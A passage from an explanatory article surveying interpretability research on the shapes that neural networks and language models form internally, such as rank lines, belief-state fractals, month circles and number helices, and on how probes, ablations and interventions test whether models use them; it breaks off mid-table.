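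He and colleagues prove that the simpler formula stays close to ordinary training for a limited time, but the theorem is about where training eventually ends. They also prove that a sufficiently wide network gets every answer right for certain commutative groups, including addition modulo an odd number. For groups in which order matters, they support this only with experiments.

The theorem does not predict which representation a neuron will learn. In experiments with permutations of four objects, neurons learned larger representations more often, apparently because random starting weights contain more of them. But Chughtai and colleagues' networks never used the largest representation for five objects. The difference may come from the number of neurons a representation requires, which has no effect when each neuron trains by itself.

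The theorem also doesn't predict cosets. A rank-one neuron can be built from any point b, but it is constant on cosets only if b is special, like one of the five evenly spaced points. The theorem therefore supports only the matrix half of the combined explanation. The cosets probably come from something it leaves out, such as ReLU, weight decay or the interaction between neurons.

Both original teams could inspect every weight and run the network on every possible input, and they had a complete mathematical theory of the task. They still reached different conclusions, much as researchers did over Clock and Pizza. Their ablations showed that certain quantities were present and necessary, but matrix entries and coset membership largely occur together in this task. Their analyses did not establish how the neurons' activities add up to the right answer, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand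 that in only about half of their own networks.

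## Does the same happen with orderings, maps and hidden states?

Circles and matrices suit tasks in which an operation combines two elements into a third. Ranking people by height and finding a way through a city involve no such operation. Networks trained on problems like these can also form shapes that fit the problem, but some networks predict very well without a consistent internal map.

### Orderings learned from neighbours

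If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. Psychologists call this transitive inference, and they test it in people and animals by teaching only neighbouring pairs and then asking about distant ones. Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) gave the test to recurrent networks in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*. The units in these networks feed activity back to one another, so the network can retain an input after it has gone.

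Each of the seven items, A to G, was a list of 100 random numbers, so the inputs gave no information about the ranking. The network received one item, then nothing for a while, then a second item, and had to pick the higher-ranked of the two. Kay and colleagues trained it on the six neighbouring pairs in both orders (12 cases) and held out the other 30.

Every network learned the 12 training cases, but some made mistakes on the 30 held-out cases. When the researchers started with small weights and penalised large weights and strong activity, all 200 networks got every held-out case right. With large starting weights and no penalties, 162 of 200 did. Only 65 did when the researchers also fixed the input weights at random values, so that training could change the connections among the units but not how items entered the network.

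Simpler networks that received both items at once always generalised, because they gave each item a score and subtracted one score from the other. Training on the first pair pushes A's score above B's, and training on the second pushes B's above C's. A's score must then also be above C's, so the network gets A and C right without having seen them together. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why transformers can learn transitive inference from linear regression, a task that also encourages a separate score for each item.

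The recurrent networks have to subtract across a delay. In those with trainable input weights and strong penalties, the items lay close to a straight line in activation space, in order of rank. During the delay, the activity rotated about half a turn, which reversed the line. Suppose the items run from A at 3 to G at −3, with B at 2 and E at −1. If B comes first, its activity goes from 2 to −2 during the delay. Adding E gives −3, and the negative sign means that the first item ranks higher. If E comes first, its activity goes from −1 to 1, and adding B gives 3, which means that the second item ranks higher.

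Kay and colleagues extracted this rotation from a network as a two-dimensional linear system and found that this system could separate the correct choices by itself. This is evidence that the line and its rotation are enough for the task, but it doesn't establish that the full network depends on them.

If items are represented as positions on a line, comparisons should also be easier when the items are farther apart. Suppose random noise makes 16% of comparisons between neighbours come out wrong. If the noise is normally distributed and stays the same size, the error falls to about 2% for items two places apart and 0.1% for items three places apart. If comparisons instead rely on chaining together facts about neighbours, they should be harder when the items are farther apart. If each link fails 16% of the time, a chain of three contains at least one failure 41% of the time.

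When Kay and colleagues added noise to their networks, accuracy rose with the distance between the two items, as expected if the items lie along a line. The networks also did better on pairs that included A or G. People and animals show both patterns.

However, shapes other than a line also work. On a straightness scale from 0 to 1, networks with fixed input weights scored 0.29 at the start of the delay, about the same as random points. By the end of the delay, the score rose to 0.73 with strong penalties but only 0.39 with the weakest constraints, and 65 of the networks with the weakest constraints still generalised. In some networks, the items formed a V.

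The networks with the straightest lines were also a poor match for human behaviour. In an online experiment, Kay and colleagues analysed 292 people who had learned the neighbouring pairs better than chance. These people tended to respond faster when A or G came first, whereas the networks consistently responded faster when A or G came second. People and networks showed the same distance effect, so that effect alone is weak evidence that a brain uses the same geometry as a network.

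### Why a line, and whether it matters

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, attributes the line to weight decay. Suppose a network scores each item by measuring its embedding along one fixed direction, and neighbours' scores must differ by at least 1. Any part of an embedding perpendicular to that direction makes the embedding longer without changing the score, so weight decay removes it, leaving the items on a line. Weight decay also favours the scores with the smallest sum of squares, which for five items are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

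Singh trained a one-layer transformer on neighbouring pairs from 15 items. The items' positions along the main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.96 with their ranks, but the end items lay further out than equal spacing predicts. Singh attributes this to end items having only one neighbour, but the proof already accounts for that and still gives equal spacing. A better explanation may be that the usual training loss keeps falling as the gaps widen. Widening the last gap means moving only one item outwards, while widening a middle gap means moving about half of them, so weight decay limits the middle gaps more.

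The line was temporary in these transformers. It formed as accuracy on distant pairs rose, well after the networks had learned their training pairs. With further training, the line weakened and accuracy on distant pairs fell. Singh measured the shape when this accuracy peaked and describes the evidence as correlational.

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, tested the causal claim. They trained transformers to solve ordering problems step by step, then trained them further on one fixed ordering of seven items. When they erased the direction in activation space that encoded rank at every layer, accuracy on the familiar ordering fell substantially. Erasing it made little difference when the transformers received a new ordering as a list of neighbouring pairs and reasoned through it. Disabling two attention heads that read the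 list substantially reduced accuracy on new orderings but had little effect on the familiar one.

The pattern of errors also reversed on new orderings. Accuracy fell with distance, as expected if each extra link is another chance to go wrong. The researchers found the same reversal in 40 people and in most of the language models they tested. The line therefore seems to be a way of storing a familiar ordering, and these transformers used a different method for an unfamiliar one.

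The two methods could also conflict. If the listed pairs reversed the familiar ordering, a transformer usually followed the familiar one when it answered immediately. It needed several reasoning steps to follow the list, and more for items that were further apart. Erasing the rank direction removed the bias toward the familiar ordering, which is further evidence that the transformers used that direction.

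Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 100 conflicting orderings of the same items. Which method a transformer learned depended on how often each ordering appeared in its training examples. When a few orderings made up most of the examples, the transformers became better at familiar orderings. When all 100 were equally common, they became better at new ones. Across a wide range between these extremes, the same transformer did well at both.

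A line is less useful for relations more complicated than a single list. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) varied the breadth of a set of relations while keeping its depth at 30. Accuracy on distant pairs fell quickly with breadth, except in a model that produced a reasoning trace. Networks can join two lists, however. In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, networks whose connections changed during the task learned the lists ABCD and EFGH separately and then learned how D compares with E. After that, they could compare items across the lists. If each list has its own line, learning that one fact has to move four items at once.

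### Maps from memorised links

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found that models arrange places in space even when the links between them are arbitrary. An ordering has a rule, since every distant comparison follows from the neighbouring ones, but these links have none. Knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others, so a table seems the natural way to store them.

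Their main task used a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Many separate paths of equal length led outwards from a central node. The models learned every link as a separate example, with one node as the input and its neighbour as the answer. Given the node at the end of a path, they also had to list the route's nodes from the centre to that end.

The first step of the route is the hardest, because nothing about the central node indicates which path to take. With a table of links, the model would have to trace the path backwards from its end, one lookup at a time, before it could give the first step. Some paths were 10 links long. If training provides no feedback on the intermediate lookups, the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with path length.

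Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed that feedback by training the models on only the first step of 75% of the paths. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, both transformers and Mamba, a sequence model with a different design, reached accuracies as high as 100% on the remaining paths.

This is possible because nodes on the same path had similar embeddings, even if no training example contained both of them. To choose the first step, a model only needs to find the central node's neighbour whose embedding is most similar to the end node's. This replaces a search through up to 10 links with a single comparison. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their starting values, models failed at the task. This suggests that learning the arrangement matters, although freezing embeddings during training is a less direct test than changing them in a trained model.

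The arrangement also formed in models trained on the links alone, so it doesn't depend on the route-finding examples. When the researchers then trained these models on first steps, the models reached high accuracy on paths they had never seen in full.

Lack of space doesn't explain the geometry either. The embeddings had about 400 numbers, theoretically enough for a layer to store some 160,000 links in a table. On small graphs, the same designs could learn all the links with frozen embeddings, and the geometry still formed without weight decay. A table was also quicker to learn, taking two updates in wide models of a small graph, while the geometry took about 100.

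Noroozizadeh and colleagues also reject a last explanation, that the network learns the geometry because it is simpler than a table. A circle replaces thousands of separate sums in modular addition, but a geometry saves little in a graph with about as many links as nodes. They calculate that a table is at most twice as complex as the geometry there, whether complexity is measured in bits or by the size of the weights. Their argument is informal, and they allow that a subtler measure of simplicity might favour the geometry.

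They make more progress in explaining where the shape comes from. Suppose a model has to memorise only which hours are next to each other on a clock. Give every hour a number, then replace each number with the sum of its two neighbours' numbers. If the numbers follow a wave that completes one cycle around the clock, this multiplies the wave by 2 cos 30°, or about 1.73. A wave that completes two cycles is multiplied by 2 cos 60°, which is 1. After five repetitions, which correspond to routes of five links, the first wave is about 15.6 times its original size and the second is still its original size.

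Slow waves therefore carry information about distant hours. These waves are eigenvectors of the table of links. If a model stores the links mainly through the slowest wave that isn't constant, its embeddings contain the cosine and sine of each hour's angle, and the hours lie on a circle. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such a two-dimensional arrangement for a ring of nodes in a simple two-layer model, even though the model could use 100 numbers for each node.

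In some deeper models, neighbours lay far apart. On the clock, a wave that alternates between +1 and −1 is multiplied by −2, so it is also strong. It puts neighbouring hours on opposite sides and hours two apart together. Deeper models can use this wave, but the two-layer model cannot. An arrangement with neighbours far apart looks wrong in a plot, but it still reflects the links.

However, the two-layer model cannot store an ordinary table, so it cannot explain why a deeper model, which can, moves from a table to a geometry. Weight decay probably isn't the whole explanation. Singh's transformers never formed a line without it, but the geometry of small graphs did not require it. It is also unclear how far the result extends, since the route-finding experiments used artificial symbols and graphs shaped like stars or trees, and the large graphs required training on the links in both directions.

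### The beliefs of an ideal observer

Some problems have a state that changes over time and can't be observed directly. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who knows this pattern but starts at an unknown point has to work out which of the three comes next.

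At first, each possibility has a probability of one third. Suppose that the observer sees a 1. It was either the fixed 1, with a probability of 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, or the random digit, with a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing both by their total of 1/2 gives 2/3 and 1/3. After the fixed 1 comes the random digit, and after the random digit comes the fixed 0, so those are now the probabilities for what comes next. Repeating the calculation for each new symbol gives the following:

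| Symbols seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three probabilities in the middle columns make up the observer's belief state. Because they add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle. The starting belief state is in the centre, and certainty is at a corner.

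The last two rows give the same prediction for the next symbol, but an observer should still distinguish them. The symbol after next is certainly 0 after "0, 1", but it is 1 with probability 3/4 after "1, 0". Shai and colleagues therefore predicted that a network trained only to guess the next symbol would represent the whole belief state.

Shai and colleagues tested this on a process with three hidden states that produces the letters A, B and C. Its belief states form a fractal, a pattern with detail at ever smaller scales, inside the triangle. The transformer received sequences of letters but no information about the states. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the correct belief states, and the mapped points closely reproduced the fractal.

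Fitting a map to a known answer can make structure seem to be there when it isn't, so the researchers checked for this. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each sequence had the wrong one, the map put all the points near the centre. The fractal also became clearer during training as the network's predictions improved.

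Even so, the fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. For this process, the probabilities of the next letter have much the same geometry as the belief states, so a network that predicts accurately has to produce something like the fractal anyway.

A better test comes from a process that produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the transformer's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The final layer had lost the distinctions between belief states that give the same prediction, and these appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all layers. This supports the claim that the transformer contains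 the belief states, but a linear fit does not show that it predicts by updating them.

### Boards, streets and planets

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to continue lists of moves. It received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules, but nearly all its predicted moves were legal.

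The researchers used probes to test whether the transformer tracked the board. Probes are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Non-linear probes predicted with high accuracy whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes could not, so the transformer seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

The problem was the choice of labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes are highly accurate by the fourth layer if their labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of colours. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed direction stands for black. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the new labels work even with a one-layer model.

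Both the 2022 and 2023 studies also edited the transformer's activations as if a disc belonged to the other player, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) regards this as confirmation that the board representation has a causal role. It is better evidence than only being able to read the board from the activations. According to later work summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the transformer first updates the board and then works out the legal moves from it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the earlier methods but reports what it considers more direct evidence for the hypothesis, using models such as GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

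Reading a board from activations does not show how consistently a model keeps track of it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests this consistency through models' outputs, using models trained on taxi routes. Suppose two routes bring a taxi to the same corner on the way to the same destination. Any series of turns that is possible after one route is possible after the other, so a model with a consistent map should treat them alike. The measure of this is called compression precision. Other measures test whether the model distinguishes routes that end in different places. The measures are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, according to which two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations.

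A model trained on random walks through the streets had a compression precision of 100% when the test compared only the next turn, but 50% when it compared continuations long enough to reveal any difference. A model can therefore give correct next turns even if its map is inconsistent.

On the same measures, the original Othello model trained on randomly generated games passed, while the one trained on championship games failed. When the researchers replaced some of each model's moves with other legal moves, the model trained on random games still played almost perfectly, but the championship model failed immediately. A likely reason is that championship players avoid most legal moves, so a model trained on their games benefits less from tracking exactly which moves are legal.

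*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets had also learned Newton's law of gravity, under which doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force between them to a quarter. The method, called an inductive bias probe, gives a trained model a small amount of data from a new task and examines how it extrapolates. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have predicted other forces correctly after seeing a few examples. But when the researchers used symbolic regression to find a formula that fit its predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

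The paper also reports that models that score better on such probes do better after further training on tasks that depend on the same underlying system. How accurately a model predicts orbits is therefore a poor guide to whether it will be useful for calculating forces.

Despite this failure, the model may have learned something general about orbits. Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, and predicting the next position requires only the path. A model could therefore represent the geometry of ellipses well and still extrapolate forces badly. The probe compares the model with a law that researchers already have in mind, so a poor score doesn't show what the model learned instead.

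## Where do the circles and curves in language models come from?

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits, and is trained to predict the next one. The text includes some sums and calendars along with much else. A circle of months in such a model therefore has more possible causes than a circle in a network trained only on addition. It may form because it helps with questions about dates, or because people write about January and February in similar ways.

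### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for shapes without choosing the concepts beforehand. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a pattern of activity as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and plotted the activity each group could reconstruct. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, an early language model, one showed the days of the week in a circle, another the months, and another the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion weights.

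Engels and colleagues next asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama got 29 and 143. The researchers then took the activity at the word "Monday", found the plane in which the days came closest to a circle, and moved the activity to another day's position. They set everything outside the plane to its average, so that no other trace of Monday could influence the answer. In the early layers, this moved the logits towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activity did.

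This is good evidence that the circle supplies the day used in the calculation, but the model doesn't necessarily add by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, is asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

They showed this by copying part of the activity from a month question into an ordinary addition question. The model then output 14, or sometimes 114. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and it never gave a month. A circle of twelve months can't explain this, because 3 and 15 are at the same point on it, yet questions with these two sums produced different numbers. The sum was in place by layer 18, but they could reliably find a circle for the answer at the end of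 the question only from layers 22 to 25.

The two studies are compatible if the circle at the word "August" represents the month and later layers convert it into the number 8. Engels and colleagues' intervention would then change which month the model adds to, but not how it adds.

GPT-2 is an even clearer example of a model that has circles but can't do the matching calculation. It answered 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, close to the roughly 7 and 12 expected from guessing, so its circles can't have come from skill at this task.

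It is also doubtful that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if positions between days stood for times of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

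When the researchers moved the model's activity halfway from one day to the next, the train departure time it predicted changed by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same length outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. Their sample of ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps between days either. After they removed the shift that the preceding words gave to all seven days alike, the days formed seven separate clusters. The days are therefore more accurately described as seven points arranged in a ring than as a circle.

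### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models, each with six to eight billion weights, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They concentrated on GPT-J, which got 80.5% of the sums right. Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's activity for different numbers and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The period is how far one counts before the wave repeats. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 fall at the same point, so the circle encodes the last digit. The activity also contained a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lay roughly in order. Moving around a circle while advancing along a line traces a helix, the shape of a spring. Their version of the helix has one line and four circles, with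 periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so it describes each number with nine quantities, which are the number itself and a cosine and a sine for each circle.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum, such as 20 + 30, and replaced its activity at the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number, such as 45. They then measured how much the logit of the new answer, 75, rose. At each method's best layer, substituting the actual activity for the new number raised the new answer's logit by 8.34 on average, compared with 7.21 for the nine-number helix, 6.13 for the nine main directions of variation, and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result depends on the shape and not just on having enough adjustable numbers. Removing the helix from the activity damaged addition about as much as removing the activity altogether.

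Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that attention heads copy the helices of the two numbers to the end of the question. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the angle addition in small networks, although they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The evidence is therefore strong for the addition's inputs and output but weaker for the trigonometry in between. The helix also did worse than the main directions of variation on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, which suggests that GPT-J's activity for numbers has structure that the helix leaves out.

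### A curve for position in a line

When text has a fixed line width, people can judge by eye whether the next word fits. A model that predicts the next token has to make the same judgment, but the tokens it receives have no visible length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku placed the line breaks correctly with high probability.

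Researchers averaged Haiku's activity in an early layer for each count of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of their variation. Removing these directions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also took a line of 42 characters and replaced its position on the curve with the average for other counts. This changed whether Haiku broke the line, even though the text was the same.

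The model represents the line width on a separate curve from the character count. Attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two align when the count is a particular distance short of the width. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left on the line.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in publicly available models. Probes could read the position well in Gemma-2-9B (R² = 0.87) but poorly in GPT-2 (R² = 0.36). Size alone didn't explain which models could place line breaks. Pythia-410m got 63.8% of them right, while the several times larger GPT-2-XL got 19.7%. T-Tech suspects that training text explains the difference, which is plausible, but these model families differ in other ways too. The probes also don't show whether the open models use the curve.

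### How text alone can produce a circle

Goodfire explains the circle of months through the contexts in which people mention months. January is close to December and February in the year, so similar words tend to appear around all three. A model that predicts text therefore benefits from representing these months with similar internal activity. This explains why neighbouring months lie close together, but showing why all twelve form a ring takes some mathematics.

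Imagine a year of only six months, and score how similar the contexts of two months are. A month scores 6 with itself, 3 with each neighbour, 1 with months two steps away and 0 with the month opposite. The table below compares one row of these scores with two waves that go round the year:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to month 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
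| Slow wave | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternating wave | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The table changes the size of each wave but not its shape, as in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' ring of memorised links. Multiplying the scores in the first row by the slow wave's values and adding the results gives 8, which is eight times the wave's value for month 1. The other rows give the same factor. The slow wave's partner, the sine, is also multiplied by 8, while the alternating wave and the waves that repeat twice a year only double. A constant is multiplied by 14, but it has the same value for every month, so it doesn't distinguish them.

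These waves are the table's main components because each score depends only on how far apart two months are round the year. If a model has only three numbers for each month, it reproduces the table best by keeping the constant, the cosine and the sine. The cosine and sine place the months 60° apart on a circle. The scores are then 5, 3.7, 1 and −0.3 instead of 6, 3, 1 and 0, which is close given that the model uses half as many numbers.

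*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Karkada and colleagues (2026) derived the looping shapes for months, years and places from this kind of symmetry in how often words occur together. They also found the shapes in word2vec, an older method that learns word embeddings from nearby words. Word2vec has no layers in which to calculate dates, so this is strong evidence that a circle can form without calendar arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues (2026) also trace circular arrangements to correlations in the training data, and Modell and colleagues (2025) give a more general theory relating the shape of the activity to the structure of the concept.

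The symmetry in real text is only approximate. Seven evenly spaced weekdays would be 51.4° apart, but Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44° to 60°. Their clusters also fit the account well, because statistics about seven words determine seven points and would not lead a model to put anything between them.

The same reasoning explains some of the twist in Haiku's line-position curve. In the six-month example, opposite months ended up with a similarity of −0.3 instead of the 0 in the table. Gurnee and colleagues describe a larger version, in which many points round a circle each resemble only their neighbours. Keeping only five components makes similarity fall below zero as distance grows and then rise above it again. They found this pattern in Haiku, where it appears as ripples in the curve.

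However, word statistics can't account for the line-position curve itself. No token means "42 characters since the last line break", so the model has to add up token lengths to get the count. Unlike a circle of months, which can be there as soon as the words have embeddings, the curve exists only because the model computes this count, which helps it predict line breaks.

### Periodic numbers that a probe can't read

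We can also ask where the helix comes from. Fu and colleagues' April 2026 study of number embeddings distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. The first is periodic structure, which shows up as peaks in a Fourier transform. The second is an arrangement from which a linear probe can read a number's remainder, such as its last digit (the remainder after division by 10).

Peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every model compared, including transformers such as Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, language models of other designs and older word embeddings. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text had these peaks, probably because people write round numbers more often.

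A Fourier peak doesn't guarantee that a probe can read a number's remainder from its embedding, because the Fourier transform combines evidence from many numbers while a probe classifies each one separately. Suppose an embedding is a single value, even numbers are on average 0.2 higher than odd ones, and individual numbers vary randomly by about 1. Over 1,000 numbers, the peak at period 2 will be roughly ten times as high as its surroundings, but guesses about whether a number is even, based on its embedding, will be right only about 54% of the time. Fu and colleagues prove that the peak can be arbitrarily strong while a linear probe does practically no better than chance.

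To find out when remainders become readable, they trained models with about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The scores below show how well the last digit can be read, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Muon and AdamW are optimisers, procedures that use the slope of the error to update the weights, and the LSTM is an older recurrent design. The experiments that changed the data all used a transformer trained with Muon.

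| Training condition | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer with Muon, original text | 85.4 |
| Transformer with AdamW, original text | 72.1 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Only two tokens of context | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |
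| LSTM with AdamW, original text | about 0 |

The peaks remained after all of these changes, so how often each number appears is enough to produce them, but readable remainders require information about which words and other numbers occur nearby. The LSTM had a stronger signal at period 10 than the transformer did, but differences among numbers with the same last digit obscured it. Adding connections that let activity skip layers made the LSTM's remainders readable too, so recurrence itself wasn't the obstacle.

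The optimiser mattered less than the data. Mamba-2, another design, scored 80.1 with AdamW and 76.7 with Muon, whereas the transformer scored higher with Muon. Scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed close to chance in all conditions, as expected if the structure comes from writing numbers in base ten. Readability and the peaks both grew smoothly during training, without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

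Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, and the result depended on the tokeniser, which divides text into tokens. Theirs gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token and splits longer numbers into groups of three digits, so each number in 456,789 + 123,456 becomes two tokens. The last groups add up to 789 + 456 = 1,245, but the output token can hold only three digits, 245. The 1 carries over, and the first groups give 456 + 123 + 1 = 580, so the answer is 580,245. Whatever the length of the numbers, the last token of the answer is their sum modulo 1,000, as on a clock with 1,000 hours. The other tokens follow the same rule, with a possible carry of 1.

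Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 suit this task because all three divide 1,000, so each circle continues without a break from 999 back to 0. These periods appeared with both optimisers in training on numbers of up to nine digits, and probes recovered the remainders almost perfectly.

If two numbers and their sum each fit into one token, the addition never wraps around. The training data then includes sums such as 456 + 123 = 579 but never 789 + 456, so it doesn't favour a circle with a period of 1,000 over one with a period of 1,111. In this setting, the learned structure varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights, and probes for remainders did no better than guessing. Of the two AdamW runs, one generalised late and the other never did.

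The base also matters. Training in base 15 made remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 readable, but training in base 16 produced peaks at arbitrary periods and unreadable remainders. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that 16 can't be split into smaller factors with no common divisor above 1, as 10 can be split into 2 and 5. That may explain why the familiar periods are missing, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of circles, since Nanda and colleagues' network used circles to add modulo 113, which is prime.

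Fu and colleagues warn against inferring a working representation from a Fourier spectrum, and they include Nanda and colleagues' study among those that did so. The warning is sound, but Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies and measured how much worse the model performed. Kantamneni and Tegmark's replacement experiments also provide evidence beyond the spectrum. The 2026 results do change the likely history of the helix, because ordinary text can supply both the periods and readable remainders before a model has to do any addition. This may also make addition easier to learn, since a model trained on the original text later learned sums of six and nine digits much faster than one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers.

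### Helix or heuristics?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) gives a rival account of how language models add. As Kantamneni and Tegmark summarise it, specific neurons implement heuristics, and the model has no definite algorithm. Each heuristic is a partial rule that narrows down the answer without giving it.

Three such rules are enough for 18 + 4. One neuron might raise the logits of even answers, another those of answers ending in 2 or 7, and a third those of answers between 15 and 30. No neuron performs the addition, but only 22 satisfies all three rules. "Even" is also a position on the circle with period 2, "ending in 2 or 7" is a position on the circle with period 5, and "between 15 and 30" is a rough position along the line or on the circle with period 100. A researcher would therefore find a collection of heuristics by examining these neurons one by one, or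 part of a helix by examining their combined output.

Feucht and colleagues' study tests this in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there, that write the sum. Each responded periodically, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. One neuron, for example, responded when an even and an odd number made an odd sum, which is the sort of partial rule the heuristics account predicts. But the outputs of neurons with the same period added up to an arrow pointing at the right place on that period's circle.

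When Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 neurons, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons in the layer instead, accuracy fell only to 86%, mostly because of sums in which both numbers were large. Switching off just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which is the expected effect of losing the distinction between odd and even numbers.

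Both accounts can therefore be right about the neurons, but they differ over whether the partial rules make up a general method or a patchwork that happens to cover most cases. The model uses the same few neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours, which favours a general method. However, when Feucht and colleagues tried to change the answer by moving the activity round the circles, they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not be enough to override the rest of the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together, and they found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

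The mistakes on month questions suggest that one model can combine a general method for addition with a less general step. The month twenty months after October is June, because 20 + 10 = 30 and 30 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 12. Llama-3.1-8B often gets such questions wrong. But when Feucht and colleagues copied its activity from wrongly answered month questions into addition questions, the model gave the right sum 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month. They did not analyse the conversion, which could be another calculation or a memorised list of which sums go with which months.

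## How can one tell whether a network uses the geometry it shows?

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a ring, but to find the month six months after August it adds 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers. A plot of the ring could not have revealed this. Researchers have four main ways to study a shape, and they support increasingly strong claims. A plot shows that the shape exists. A probe shows that the activations contain certain information. An ablation shows that the answers depend on the part of the activations that was removed. An intervention can show that moving the activations to another position in the shape changes the answer as predicted.

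A made-up network with three ReLU neurons shows how these methods can disagree. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The neurons apply ReLU to x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and 10(x₁ + x₂). The output adds the first two neurons and gives the third a weight of zero.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
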